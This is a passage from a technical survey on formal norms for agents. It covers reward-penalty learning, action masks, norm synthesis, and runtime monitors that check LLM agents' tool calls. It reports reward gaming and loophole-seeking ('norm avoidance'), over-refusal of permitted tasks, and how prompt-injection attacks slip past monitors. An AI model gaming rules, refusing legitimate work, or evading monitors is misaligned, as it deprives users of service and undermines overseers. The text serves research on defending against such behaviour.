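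If the norms never conflict, some policy minimises the violations of every norm at once. If some do conflict, the designer ranks them. The desired policy, which always exists, minimises violations of the highest-ranked norm. Among the policies that do this equally well, it minimises violations of the second, and so on down the list.

A program then finds weights that make the agent learn this policy:

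1. It computes the values of all policies that are optimal for some choice of positive weights, using an extension of a standard algorithm called value iteration.
2. It picks out the policy that best respects the ranking.
3. It solves a linear program for the weights with the smallest sum that still make this policy better than all the others by a fixed margin.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that, with these weights, every optimal policy respects the ranking. But the first step can take a great deal of computation, because the number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states in the extended process. Value iteration also requires the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the environment even though the learner does not.

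In the first experiment, the merchant's main duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its secondary duty was to avoid dangerous areas. The program took about two and a half hours to compute weights of 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The main duty received the smaller weight, presumably because the merchant already had a reason to go to the market to sell its goods. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which lay on every route, and avoided the second. When the ban on dangerous areas was the only norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Penalties can therefore make an agent stall if its task requires a violation.

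The second experiment reused the norms about danger and surrender. The computed weights were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the hand-picked penalties of 5 and 120, and the merchant behaved as before.

The third experiment changed the norms while the agent was acting. The ban on cutting wood had a weight of 88.1, and the permission to cut wood when carrying none came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second and then obeyed the ban. Because each norm has its own table, a designer can suspend a norm by leaving its table out of the weighted sum. However, the other tables contain estimates for an agent that was following all the norms, so the agent's behaviour may not be the best for the remaining norms.

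### Larger environments

A table with an entry for every state and action is feasible only in small worlds. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues replace the table with neural networks and test the approach on the arcade game Pac-Man. They can no longer compute the penalty weights exactly, so they search for them by training agents with different penalties.

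Neufeld and colleagues also give up the strict ranking of norms, because it fails when every course of action carries some risk. A car whose highest norm is never to hit a pedestrian would stay in the garage, since any journey makes a collision slightly more likely. Their replacement, which they report improved overall performance, lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. The designer has to choose a measure that expresses this trade-off.

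*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also combines automata with neural networks. It turns violations into penalties and weights them using a Lagrangian scheme, which typically raises the weight during training while violations exceed a set limit. In tests that included the driving simulator CARLA, the method consistently reduced violations, and its task performance remained competitive with other methods.

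### Removing illegal actions

A designer can make a forbidden action unavailable instead of penalising it. In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), each action has a formula that uses only past operators, and the agent can choose the action only while its formula is true. In the laboratory, the formula for *start* would be "true S approved", and every other action would have the formula "true".

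To evaluate these formulas, the mask stores the truth values of their parts from the previous step, as in the earlier construction for past formulas. The learner receives these values together with its own state. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the learner can still learn the best policy that respects the mask, provided at least one action is always available.

A *shield* is an older way to do the same thing. Its designer writes a safety formula about the future and supplies a simplified model of the environment, and a program uses them to work out which actions are safe. This can take double-exponential time in the length of the formula. A mask takes much less computation and can impose the same restrictions if it has the same information, but its designer must work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation. Suppose a water tank must stay below 100 litres, its valve must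 stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and up to two litres flow in per second. The mask's designer must then allow the agent to open the valve only at 93 litres or less, since six more litres could bring the level to 99. A program that builds a shield would calculate this limit from the model.

Varricchione and colleagues compared a mask with a restraining bolt in the party example, now with four guests. The masked robot never served a guest improperly, while the robot with the bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations. The masked robot also learned the task faster, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

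A second test used a boat that was meant to sail clockwise around a track. It earned 3 points for entering a checkpoint from the correct side and lost 1 point per step. An ordinary learner moved back and forth over a single checkpoint because this earned more than sailing laps. With a mask that allowed each direction of movement only after certain checkpoints, the boat learned to sail full laps.

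Masking is a form of regimentation, so it cannot handle cases where a violation is unavoidable. A mask that banned the merchant from all dangerous areas would leave it no way to reach the market, and the duty to surrender its goods would never apply. Like a guard, a mask can enforce a duty to file a report only if the duty has a deadline.

### Norm avoidance

An agent trained with penalties learns to avoid the penalties, and the resulting behaviour may not be what the designer wanted. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call behaviour "norm avoidance" when it follows a norm's formal rules but exploits loopholes to get around the norm's purpose.

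An agent can avoid violating a conditional norm by avoiding the condition that triggers it. The laboratory agent has to file its results once an experiment finishes, so it could avoid this duty by leaving every experiment unfinished. The violation specification would stay false, and the agent would receive no penalty. But avoiding a trigger can also be the right behaviour. The merchant that goes around a dangerous area never has to surrender its goods there, which is the best outcome under both norms. The automaton for the conditional norm cannot distinguish the two cases, because the trigger never occurs in either. The designer has to add another norm or reward, such as one for finishing experiments.

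An agent can also avoid a penalty by bringing about an exception to the norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of dog adoptions, which rose during COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside. In a version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

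Alcaraz defines norm avoidance for cases of this second kind. An exception has lifted the norm, and the agent then does what the norm would otherwise forbid. There are two excuses:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing some goal in a fully compliant way, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without causing the exception.

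As worded, the definition requires both excuses, but Alcaraz's test cases make sense only if one is enough. An agent counts as having caused the exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have.

Alcaraz proposes three learning methods that rank objectives strictly. The simplest minimises violations first, then minimises forbidden behaviour under exceptions that the agent caused, and then maximises reward. The second adds two objectives before reward: reaching the agent's goals and using exceptions as little as possible, whoever caused them. The third also lets the agent use an exception that it caused while compliantly pursuing another goal.

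The tests are six small deterministic problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. In another, a household may buy from the national grid only if it has received too little energy from a shared pool, so it deliberately takes too little. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, while the three methods succeeded in four, five and six respectively. Because Alcaraz used the definition to decide which behaviour was correct, these results show that the third method implements the definition, but not that the definition is right.

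The approval norm shows why the definition is open to dispute. Suppose the laboratory bans all experiments and treats approval as an exception. An agent that submits a proposal brings about the exception and then does what the ban forbids. If experimenting is the agent's only goal, neither excuse applies. This case has the same structure as that of the household that takes too little energy, and all three methods would keep the agent from experimenting. But if the norm bans only *unapproved* experiments, approval is part of the norm and the same behaviour complies. The automaton and the penalties can be identical in both versions. Alcaraz acknowledges that programs cannot easily distinguish a norm's basic content from its exceptions without more expert knowledge.

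Whether avoidance counts as compliance therefore depends on the norm's purpose. It does count under the violation specification. Alcaraz accepts that people have a right to adopt a dog for whatever reason they like, but argues that artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. This requires the designer to state the purpose of each exception in a form the agent can learn from. An exception limited to dogs owned before the lockdown, for instance, would leave the agent nothing to exploit.

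### What a learned policy guarantees

The results about optimal policies apply only once learning has succeeded. Q-learning with a table reaches an optimal policy given enough time, as Alechina and Logan note, but this result does not extend to neural networks in general. While it is still learning, an agent that learns from penalties has to break a norm to discover the penalty. Training in a simulator makes these violations harmless, but what the agent learns there applies to the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate. A mask prevents violations during training too, provided that its sensors are reliable and its formulas express the norm correctly.

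Even an optimal policy may violate norms. De Giacomo and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee compliance during or after training, because a designer can ask for something impossible. The ranked norms have a stronger guarantee, but it concerns the expected *discounted* number of violations. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for less than one violation now (2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96), so an optimal policy can delay violations even when this leads to more of them.

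Penalties also do little to deter rare violations. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a norm and the penalty is 100 points, the expected penalty is 0.1 points, and the agent will take the action whenever it gains more than that. A designer who cannot accept that risk needs a mask or a much larger penalty, and the larger penalty may make the agent stall.

After training, the designer can use a probabilistic model checker to compute how likely the learned policy is to violate the norm. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that this check, unlike learning, requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the facts in the norm.

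## Norms that compare data: the tool calls of language-model agents

Training with penalties requires access to the model, which developers who build on a commercial large language model (LLM) often lack. They can still check what the resulting agent does. An LLM agent acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a request, such as one to look up an order or issue a refund, and a program carries it out and returns the result. A checker can sit between the model and the program.

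Many norms about tool calls compare data. Suppose a shop's agent may refund a customer only after verifying that customer. This norm resembles the approval norm, but if the labels record only "verified" and "refund", the approval acceptor will accept a run in which the agent verifies Ana and then refunds Ben.

### Why a finite automaton is not enough

Each letter therefore has to identify the customer, and the automaton's state has to record which customers the agent has verified. With *n* customers there are 2^*n* possible sets of verified customers, and the automaton needs a state for each, for the same reason as with the sets of sample codes earlier. Twenty customers require more than a million states. If the number of customers has no limit, no finite automaton can express the norm. There are three common remedies.

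**One copy per value.** When a customer first appears, the monitor starts a new copy of the three-state acceptor and passes it only the events that concern that customer, so 20 customers need 20 copies. The contract monitor of Modgil and colleagues worked this way, making a copy of its network for each order.

A register automaton has finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each of which stores one value. Its transitions can test whether a new value equals a stored one. One register is enough for the rule "refund only the customer verified most recently", but not for the original rule. Once the agent has verified two customers, a deterministic automaton with one register can store only one of them, so it cannot distinguish the other from an unverified customer. With *k* registers, the same problem arises once the agent has verified *k* + 1 customers.

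**First-order temporal logic.** This logic adds variables and quantifiers to the temporal operators. The refund rule becomes

∀*c* G (refund(*c*) → Y (true S verified(*c*))),

which means that for every customer *c*, a refund to *c* requires an earlier verification of *c*. A monitor can keep a table of verified customers and look up each refund in it. A formula can also relate several values, as in a rule that somebody other than the employee who requested a refund must approve it. A separate automaton for each order would also need a register for the employee's name to check this.

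The first and third remedies need more memory as the number of customers grows, which is rarely a problem for a program that only monitors. But to check every possible run in advance, the designer usually has to limit the number of customers, because the product would otherwise be infinite.

### From a tool call to an event

A refund call typically contains an order number but not a customer's name, so the call alone does not show whether the agent verified the right person. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that records each call's tool name, arguments and output, along with the relevant stored data just before the call. The tools' developers supply read-only functions that fetch the stored data. One rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already searched for a user by email and the user it found owns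 that order.

The checker can read a call's arguments before the tool runs but can read the result only afterwards, so a norm about results cannot block the call that produces them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks each call before it runs and the result when it arrives. ContrAgent can withhold a result from the model, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

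ContrAgent also shows how data with unlimited possible values can be reduced to a finite alphabet. If refunds need approval and may not exceed $42, the monitor computes whether "amount ≤ 42" is true for each call, and the automaton reads only the result. Counters and stored values stay outside the automaton. If an agent with approval proposes a $50 refund, the comparison is false and ContrAgent blocks the call.

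### When the label is wrong

An automaton that encodes a norm correctly can still return a wrong verdict if it reads a wrong letter, for example because a label omits a value. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that must check the distance before any booking and may not book flights on routes shorter than 500 km. The paper's system, also called MENTOR, tracks each route separately. If the labels left out the route, one short trip would lead to a ban on all flights, including the 700 km flight from Toronto to Chicago.

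Classifying tools by keyword can also cause errors. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) sorted tools into classes by searching their names for certain strings. The string "ack", meant to find approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Some tools that only read data were classed as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors, without changing the norms, raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor detected from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs it flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. The keyword method agreed fully with labels assigned by hand for 47 of the 54 tool names in a test set.

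When the relevant facts are in free text, MENTOR uses a second LLM to label them. For example, its travel rules allow business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. If the labeller mistakes a preference for an urgent reason, the rest of the system will apply the rule to a false fact. In tests by Anand and colleagues, open-weight models labelled poorly, while a small commercial model did well enough and a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters matched it.

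A label is also only as reliable as its source. Kekatos and colleagues found that outsiders could influence some of the text their monitor used to infer that a recipient was trustworthy. In their tests, this problem was solved without reducing detection when the monitor accepted only answers to lookups the agent itself had made.

### Four ways to check the rules

The fourth system is AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026). Only one of the four translates its temporal rules directly into finite automata.

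| System | How the rule is written | What checks it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | First-order temporal formulas | Recursive evaluation over the trace | Scores finished traces, blocks calls, provides a training reward |
| Agent-C | Patterns such as "before" and "after", with conditions on data | A logic solver | Blocks calls and makes the model try again |
| ContrAgent | Contracts in LTLf, each with an assumption and a guarantee | Two finite automata per contract | Scores finished traces, blocks calls, reminds the model of duties |
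| MENTOR | Temporal formulas, plus separate constraints on arguments | A finite game and a logic solver | Blocks calls and suggests better ones |

AgentLTL handles quantifiers by listing the values in the trace. If three customers appear, a rule about every customer becomes three formulas, which AgentLTL evaluates separately on the trace. Each rule has a weight, and the score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 1, an agent that breaks only the second rule scores 0.625. During a run, AgentLTL can block a call only for rules whose violation shows up in a finite history, and it checks the other rules at the end.

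Agent-C translates its patterns into first-order logic and uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers, strings and other data can be true. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, it rejects the call, which corresponds to the "violated" verdict described earlier. With an open-weight model, it can back up to the start of the rejected call and generate another. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with Qwen3-8B, backing up reduced input tokens by up to 40% and output tokens by up to 54%.

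A contract in ContrAgent separates what the environment must provide from what the agent must do. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service returns valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. In practice, ContrAgent keeps only the part of each formula that the run has yet to satisfy and simplifies it after each event, rather than building the full automaton. This saves work, but the monitor may detect a violation later than the full automaton would.

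MENTOR treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. A program solves the game in advance. At each point, it marks the tools that would break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and the tools that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty. If the travel agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the distance check with the correct cities filled in. It also prevents the agent from finishing until it has booked the trip or reached a limit on the number of calls. If developers can access the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can also rule out forbidden tool names and make useful ones more likely as the model writes.

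### Compliance, task success and delay

The four papers use different benchmarks and measures, so their figures cannot be used to rank the systems. The table gives some results with and without each checker.

| System | Benchmark and model | Compliance | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | τ-bench retail, Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
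| ContrAgent | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% |
| AgentLTL | Synthetic workflows, Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 → 0.961 | 51% → 91% |
| AgentLTL | Synthetic workflows, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 → 0.823 | 94% → 71% |

For Agent-C, compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. A task counts as a success only if the agent also complied, so some of the gain in success follows from the definition. The perfect compliance scores show that Agent-C enforced its developers' rules as designed. They are weaker evidence that those rules captured the shop's policy. On 17 further retail tasks in which a user wanted something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the intended harm in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. With Agent-C, GPT-5 also reached 100% compliance, and its success rate on ordinary retail tasks rose from 71% to 74%.

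The ContrAgent evaluation defines compliance as the share of forbidden tasks the agent did not carry out, and success as the share of permitted tasks it completed. Xiao and colleagues also tried putting the procedure in the prompt. Compliance rose to 94%, but success fell to 64% because the agent refused too many permitted tasks. Using a second LLM to judge every call gave 98% compliance but only 24% success. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compliance fell to 45% with the procedure only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, since a checker cannot make a weak model more capable. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software ContrAgent is derived from.

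The delays vary widely. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds to tasks that took about two seconds, compared with 0.905 seconds for the longer prompt and 1.34 seconds for the second LLM. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds. Anand and colleagues describe MENTOR's delay as negligible.

Blocking calls can also make an agent worse at its task. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on workflows with simple arithmetic tools. AgentLTL blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it. Average compliance rose for five models, but accuracy also fell for five. Mean accuracy still rose by about two percentage points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez write that most models gained on both measures, but their detailed results do not support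 this for accuracy. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for three models.

The same score worked better as a training reward. After training on simplified workflows, Qwen3-4B answered 57% of the benchmark's tasks correctly, up from 13%, and its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. On two patterns left out of the training data, accuracy rose from 8% to 46%. But on a small test with nested loops, the trained model solved one of seven cases, whereas the original had solved six.

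Anand and colleagues tested whether guidance helps. Their measure is strict, since an agent must succeed in all five attempts at a task. With MENTOR's text feedback, GPT-5.4 mini improved in all four domains of a benchmark called MANTRA:

- Operations: from 62% to 77%
- Sneaky Sasquatch: from 49% to 63%
- Retail: from 21% to 40%
- Airline: from 34% to 61%

Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved in all four, though only from 23% to 26% in retail. The open-weight model Gemma 4 reached 72% on the operations tasks with MENTOR, compared with 51% alone and 62% with AgentSpec. AgentSpec applied rules from the same translation process but gave less guidance. The standard errors are about seven points, so the ten-point difference between the two systems is by itself weak evidence that guidance helps. Anand and colleagues also observed that agents without guidance kept repeating blocked calls.

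Scoring finished traces can reveal problems that outcome tests miss. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. ContrAgent found no task that the agent completed in all four attempts without a violation. But most violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the agent completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains compliantly in all four attempts, so a single compliance figure can depend heavily on a rule that may matter little.

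### An offline study with first-order monitors

Kekatos and colleagues studied what first-order temporal monitors could detect in existing benchmark logs, without running any agents. They converted the recorded tool calls into events and gave them to MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted things, disabled protections, moved money, sent data out, or changed settings or devices.

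| Logs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the logs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the rules raise too many false alarms for automatic blocking. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because honest customers also move money. The false alarms came from the logs rather than the logic, since none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval. The rule "a payment requires approval" therefore flagged every payment, and a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

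Rules that compared data did better. One flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account records. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced the share of harmless GPT-4o banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. The GPT-4o samples were small, with only 25 harmless banking runs, but the pattern held across 700 such runs pooled from many models, where the payee rule cleared 75 runs that the rule that flagged every payment had caught.

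A flag raised after the harmful step is too late to prevent it. A general rule flagged 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks before the final harmful call and another 17.7% at that call, while the rest went undetected.

The logs could not test several important kinds of policy:

- Rules about approval had almost nothing to work with. Approvals appeared in 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 R-Judge records, as well as in none of the AgentDojo runs.
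- Rules with time limits, such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old", need timestamps, which none of the three benchmarks recorded.
- Rules about the system's condition, or about whether an action can be undone, need information that was also missing.

Better record-keeping would not be enough for AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, at the start, and the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so researchers cannot use it to measure how many a monitor would catch. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to demonstrate time limits. On those logs, MonPoly correctly allowed an action 12 hours after consent and flagged the same action after 48 hours.

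ContrAgent did much better on two of the same benchmarks. On R-Judge it detected 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. On AgentDojo it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18% to 5.3% while interfering with 0.8% of legitimate tasks. But Xiao and colleagues based their R-Judge rules on the benchmark's list of risks, and for AgentDojo they used its task descriptions to determine which targets were legitimate. A company's monitor would rarely have such information about each new request.

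### Who should write the rules

Most policies exist only as ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how to turn them into formal rules. Anand and colleagues argue that writing rules by hand takes too much work and that even experts make mistakes in temporal logic. In MENTOR, one LLM translates the manual into formal rules, while another writes test traces and labels them compliant or non-compliant. A program compares these labels with the results of checking the traces against the rules, and the models revise their work until they match or the process reaches a limit. A third LLM settles disagreements. A match does not prove the rules correct, because both models may misread the manual in the same way. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this step and found that compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation.

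Elkoussy and Perez write rules directly in terms of the tools and their arguments, which removes translation as a source of error. In practice, domain experts would have to write these rules, and the researchers did not study how often the experts would make mistakes. In their benchmark, a program generated the rules from correct example traces, which may not be available for real workflows.

Kamath and colleagues compared handwritten rules with rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated from the retail policy. An agent based on Qwen3-8B achieved 100% compliance and 42.11% task success with either set. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent, and the two sets of rules could still differ in ways the tests did not reveal. For example, a translated rule could require the agent to verify a customer without requiring that the order belong to that customer. The tests would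 not reveal this mistake if every simulated customer asked only about their own orders.

ContrAgent uses an LLM to draft rules from a fixed vocabulary, translates them back into English and has people review them. Its results indirectly measure the errors that remain. Xiao and colleagues applied the SOPBench rules to recorded runs of 23 models. The rules caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, compared with 98% in the live test. Correcting the most influential label raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. The rules raised false alarms on less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and on at most 4.5% for the other four.

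The paper also contains an example of how easily a formula can depart from its description. It lists the rule that after reading untrusted content, an agent needs renewed confirmation before sending a message. The accompanying formula has the form

(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send,

which means that the agent may not send anything before the first confirmation. It does not mention reading. The formula therefore blocks unconfirmed messages even if the agent has read nothing untrusted, and one early confirmation permits all later messages, whatever the agent reads in between. A reviewer who saw only the English description would not notice the difference.

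### Harm that the rules do not cover

All four systems check tool calls, but an agent can do harm without making a forbidden call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% led to no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, while others affected what it wrote to the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with arguments that were legitimate in themselves. R-Judge contains many cases of bad advice or leaked private information, which explains why the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues detected so few of them. MENTOR does not check what an agent writes to people either, so Anand and colleagues do not recommend it for conversational tasks.

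An agent can satisfy a rule about text without giving a helpful answer. AgentLTL can require every file or function named in an answer to appear in something the agent has read. An answer that names no files or functions satisfies this rule automatically. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from evidence, most of the two larger models' increase in compliance came from refusals.

Blocking a tool call can itself cause harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and the checker then blocks the new one, the customer has no booking. Elkoussy and Perez point out that the right response may be to reverse earlier steps or bring in a person, depending on the case.

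Norms that span several agents are even harder to check. Suppose a shop may refund at most $1,000 a day, and two agents each have their own monitor. Each agent could refund $900 without a warning, though together they would exceed the limit. A shared counter would solve this, but the monitors would have to update it before either agent made another refund. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the stored data, but a second agent could change it after the first agent's call is checked and before that call runs. ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment and leaves the division of duties among agents to future work. AgentLTL's current rules do not cover coordination between agents, and its logic cannot express some requirements that compare possible runs, such as the requirement that two parallel calls not interfere with each other.

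## Designing norm automata and recognising them from behaviour

So far, we have taken the norm as given and looked at whether agents obey it. But agents can obey a norm without achieving its purpose. The committee in our laboratory approves every proposal immediately, so an agent that submits a proposal before each experiment complies with the approval norm, but its experiments are no safer than before. The designer can find out whether obedience would achieve the objective before any agent acts, by checking the objective on a model in which everyone complies.

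### What agents are able to do

An LTL formula describes a single run, but many objectives concern what agents can bring about, which can be expressed in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL\*). The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true if the agents in group A have strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy here is a Mealy machine that reads the states of the environment and the norms and outputs the agent's next action, which must be legal.

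Alechina and colleagues single out two kinds of objective. A *strategic permission* guarantees an ability. For example, each ambulance *i* should be able to park in its own space at the hospital:

⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩ G (readyᵢ → X parkᵢ)

A norm can achieve this by forbidding everyone else to park there. The exceptions discussed earlier only lifted a ban, but this stronger kind of permission can require new prohibitions for other agents.

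A *strategic prohibition* rules out an ability. If *D* is a group of juvenile delinquents who should not be able to organise a road race, the objective is

¬⟨⟨*D*⟩⟩ F race.

Forbidding everyone to drive fast would achieve this but also slow down the ambulances. A ban that applies only to *D* avoids the problem. When designers add a norm, they can protect earlier objectives by joining them to the new objective with "and".

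The formula about the race means only that *D* cannot force a race by itself, so a race may still take place if the others cooperate. To exclude every race, the formula must name all the agents.

### When only some agents comply

A norm may achieve its objective only if certain agents obey it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study this in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, using static norms that forbid transitions, each of which is caused by exactly one agent. To model partial compliance, they delete only the forbidden transitions of the agents who comply. A group is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever that group complies, regardless of who else does.

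In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and take turns to act. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The norm requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release all of it on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to repeatedly hold everything it needs at the same time.

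If either *a* or *b* ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and the other never gets it, so both must comply. Their compliance is not enough, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner, leaving none for *b*. If *c* or *d* also complies, the objective holds.

If an objective is about every run, a group can be tested by checking the system once, with only that group complying, because further compliance only removes runs. This test can fail for objectives about what is possible. Suppose the objective is that *b* might never get what it needs. This holds if only *b* complies, since *a* can keep the printer, but not if *a* and *c* comply too. In general, the checker must consider every larger group, and the problem is co-NP-complete. It is easy to verify that the objective fails for a particular larger group, but there may be exponentially many groups to search.

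Ågotnes and colleagues also measure robustness by the number of agents who can deviate without defeating the norm. If the number must hold for any choice of agents, it is zero for the printer norm, because *a* alone can defeat it. Unlike this number, the sufficient groups show that *c* or *d* could deviate harmlessly.

### Finding a norm by adding an agent

A designer who has an objective but no norm could try out norms one by one, but there are infinitely many automata. Alechina and colleagues turn the search into a single checking problem:

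1. Add an agent 0 to the system. Each of its moves is a set of action–agent pairs.
2. Remove the actions in the chosen set from the other agents' options.
3. Check whether agent 0 has a strategy that makes the objective true.
4. If it has one, read that strategy as the norm.

The last step works because agent 0's strategy is a Mealy machine that outputs sets of illegal actions, and a norm is defined the same way.

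The check needs an extension of ATL\*, because in ordinary ATL\* each new ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ discards the strategies chosen before it. In ⟨⟨0⟩⟩⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ, agent 0 could therefore drop its bans when we evaluate what agent 1 can do. ATL\* with strategy contexts keeps earlier strategies in force, so its formula ⟨·0·⟩⟨·1·⟩φ means that agent 0 has a strategy under which agent 1 can ensure φ.

Now take the crossroads from earlier, where agent 1 drives north–south, agent 2 drives east–west, and they crash if both go at once. Agent 1 should be able to cross again and again without a crash. We can write this as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ₁, where

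ψ₁ = G ¬crash ∧ GF north ∧ GF south.

Without a norm this is false, because agent 2 might go at any step when agent 1 does. Since *noop* is always legal, agent 0 has four moves: ban nothing, ban (*go*, 1), ban (*go*, 2), or ban both. It can win by banning (*go*, 2) at every step. The corresponding norm has one state and never lets agent 2 *go*. This satisfies the objective because the objective includes nothing about agent 2's needs.

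Let us therefore add ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ψ₂, the same objective for agent 2 with east and west. The formula to check is now

⟨·0·⟩(⟨·1·⟩ψ₁ ∧ ⟨·2·⟩ψ₂).

No static norm is enough, because a static norm has to treat a state the same way every time it occurs. At the start, agent 1 is in the north and agent 2 is in the east. Agent 2 may choose never to move, so agent 1 must be able to leave from this state. That is safe only if (*go*, 1) is legal there and (*go*, 2) is not. The same argument for agent 2 requires (*go*, 2) to be legal there and (*go*, 1) to be illegal.

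Agent 0 can win with the two-state traffic light from *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*. The light bans (*go*, 2) and (*go*, 1) at alternate steps. Agent 1 goes only when (*go*, 2) is banned, and agent 2 goes only when (*go*, 1) is banned, so each can keep crossing whatever the other does.

Agent 1's guarantee depends on agent 2 stopping at red, but agent 1 can choose to wait at red without a norm requiring it. For ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ₁ alone, agent 2 is therefore a sufficient group and agent 1 is not, while the combined objective needs both agents to comply.

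### An error of one step

The published construction needs a small repair. All agents in it move at the same time, so agent 0's bans take effect one step after it chooses them, but the norm that Alechina and colleagues derive from agent 0's strategy applies the bans immediately. A norm that bans (*go*, 2) at the first step, such as the traffic light norm, therefore has no exact counterpart in their game. Letting agent 0 move just before the others at each step, as in the example above, removes the mismatch.

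A similar slip affects the paper's running example. Agent 2 can *ask* or *wait*. Asking makes "work" true at the next step, and waiting makes "rest" true. Whenever "work" holds, agent 1 should have two steps of rest immediately afterwards. The published norm makes asking illegal only from the step after "work" appears, so agent 2 can ask again straight away and the objective fails. A norm with two states works:

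- *q0*: if the letter contains "work", *ask* is illegal for agent 2 and the norm moves to *q1*. Otherwise nothing is illegal and it stays in *q0*.
- *q1*: *ask* is illegal for agent 2, and the norm returns to *q0*.

### How hard it is to find a norm

The table compares several versions of the design problem. Computation tree logic, or CTL, describes what holds on some or all continuations of a run. The two objectives for the producer and its consumers were CTL properties.

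| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Static norm for a CTL objective | NP-complete |
| Dynamic norm for a CTL objective | EXPTIME-complete |
| Dynamic norm for a strategic permission | in 2EXPTIME |
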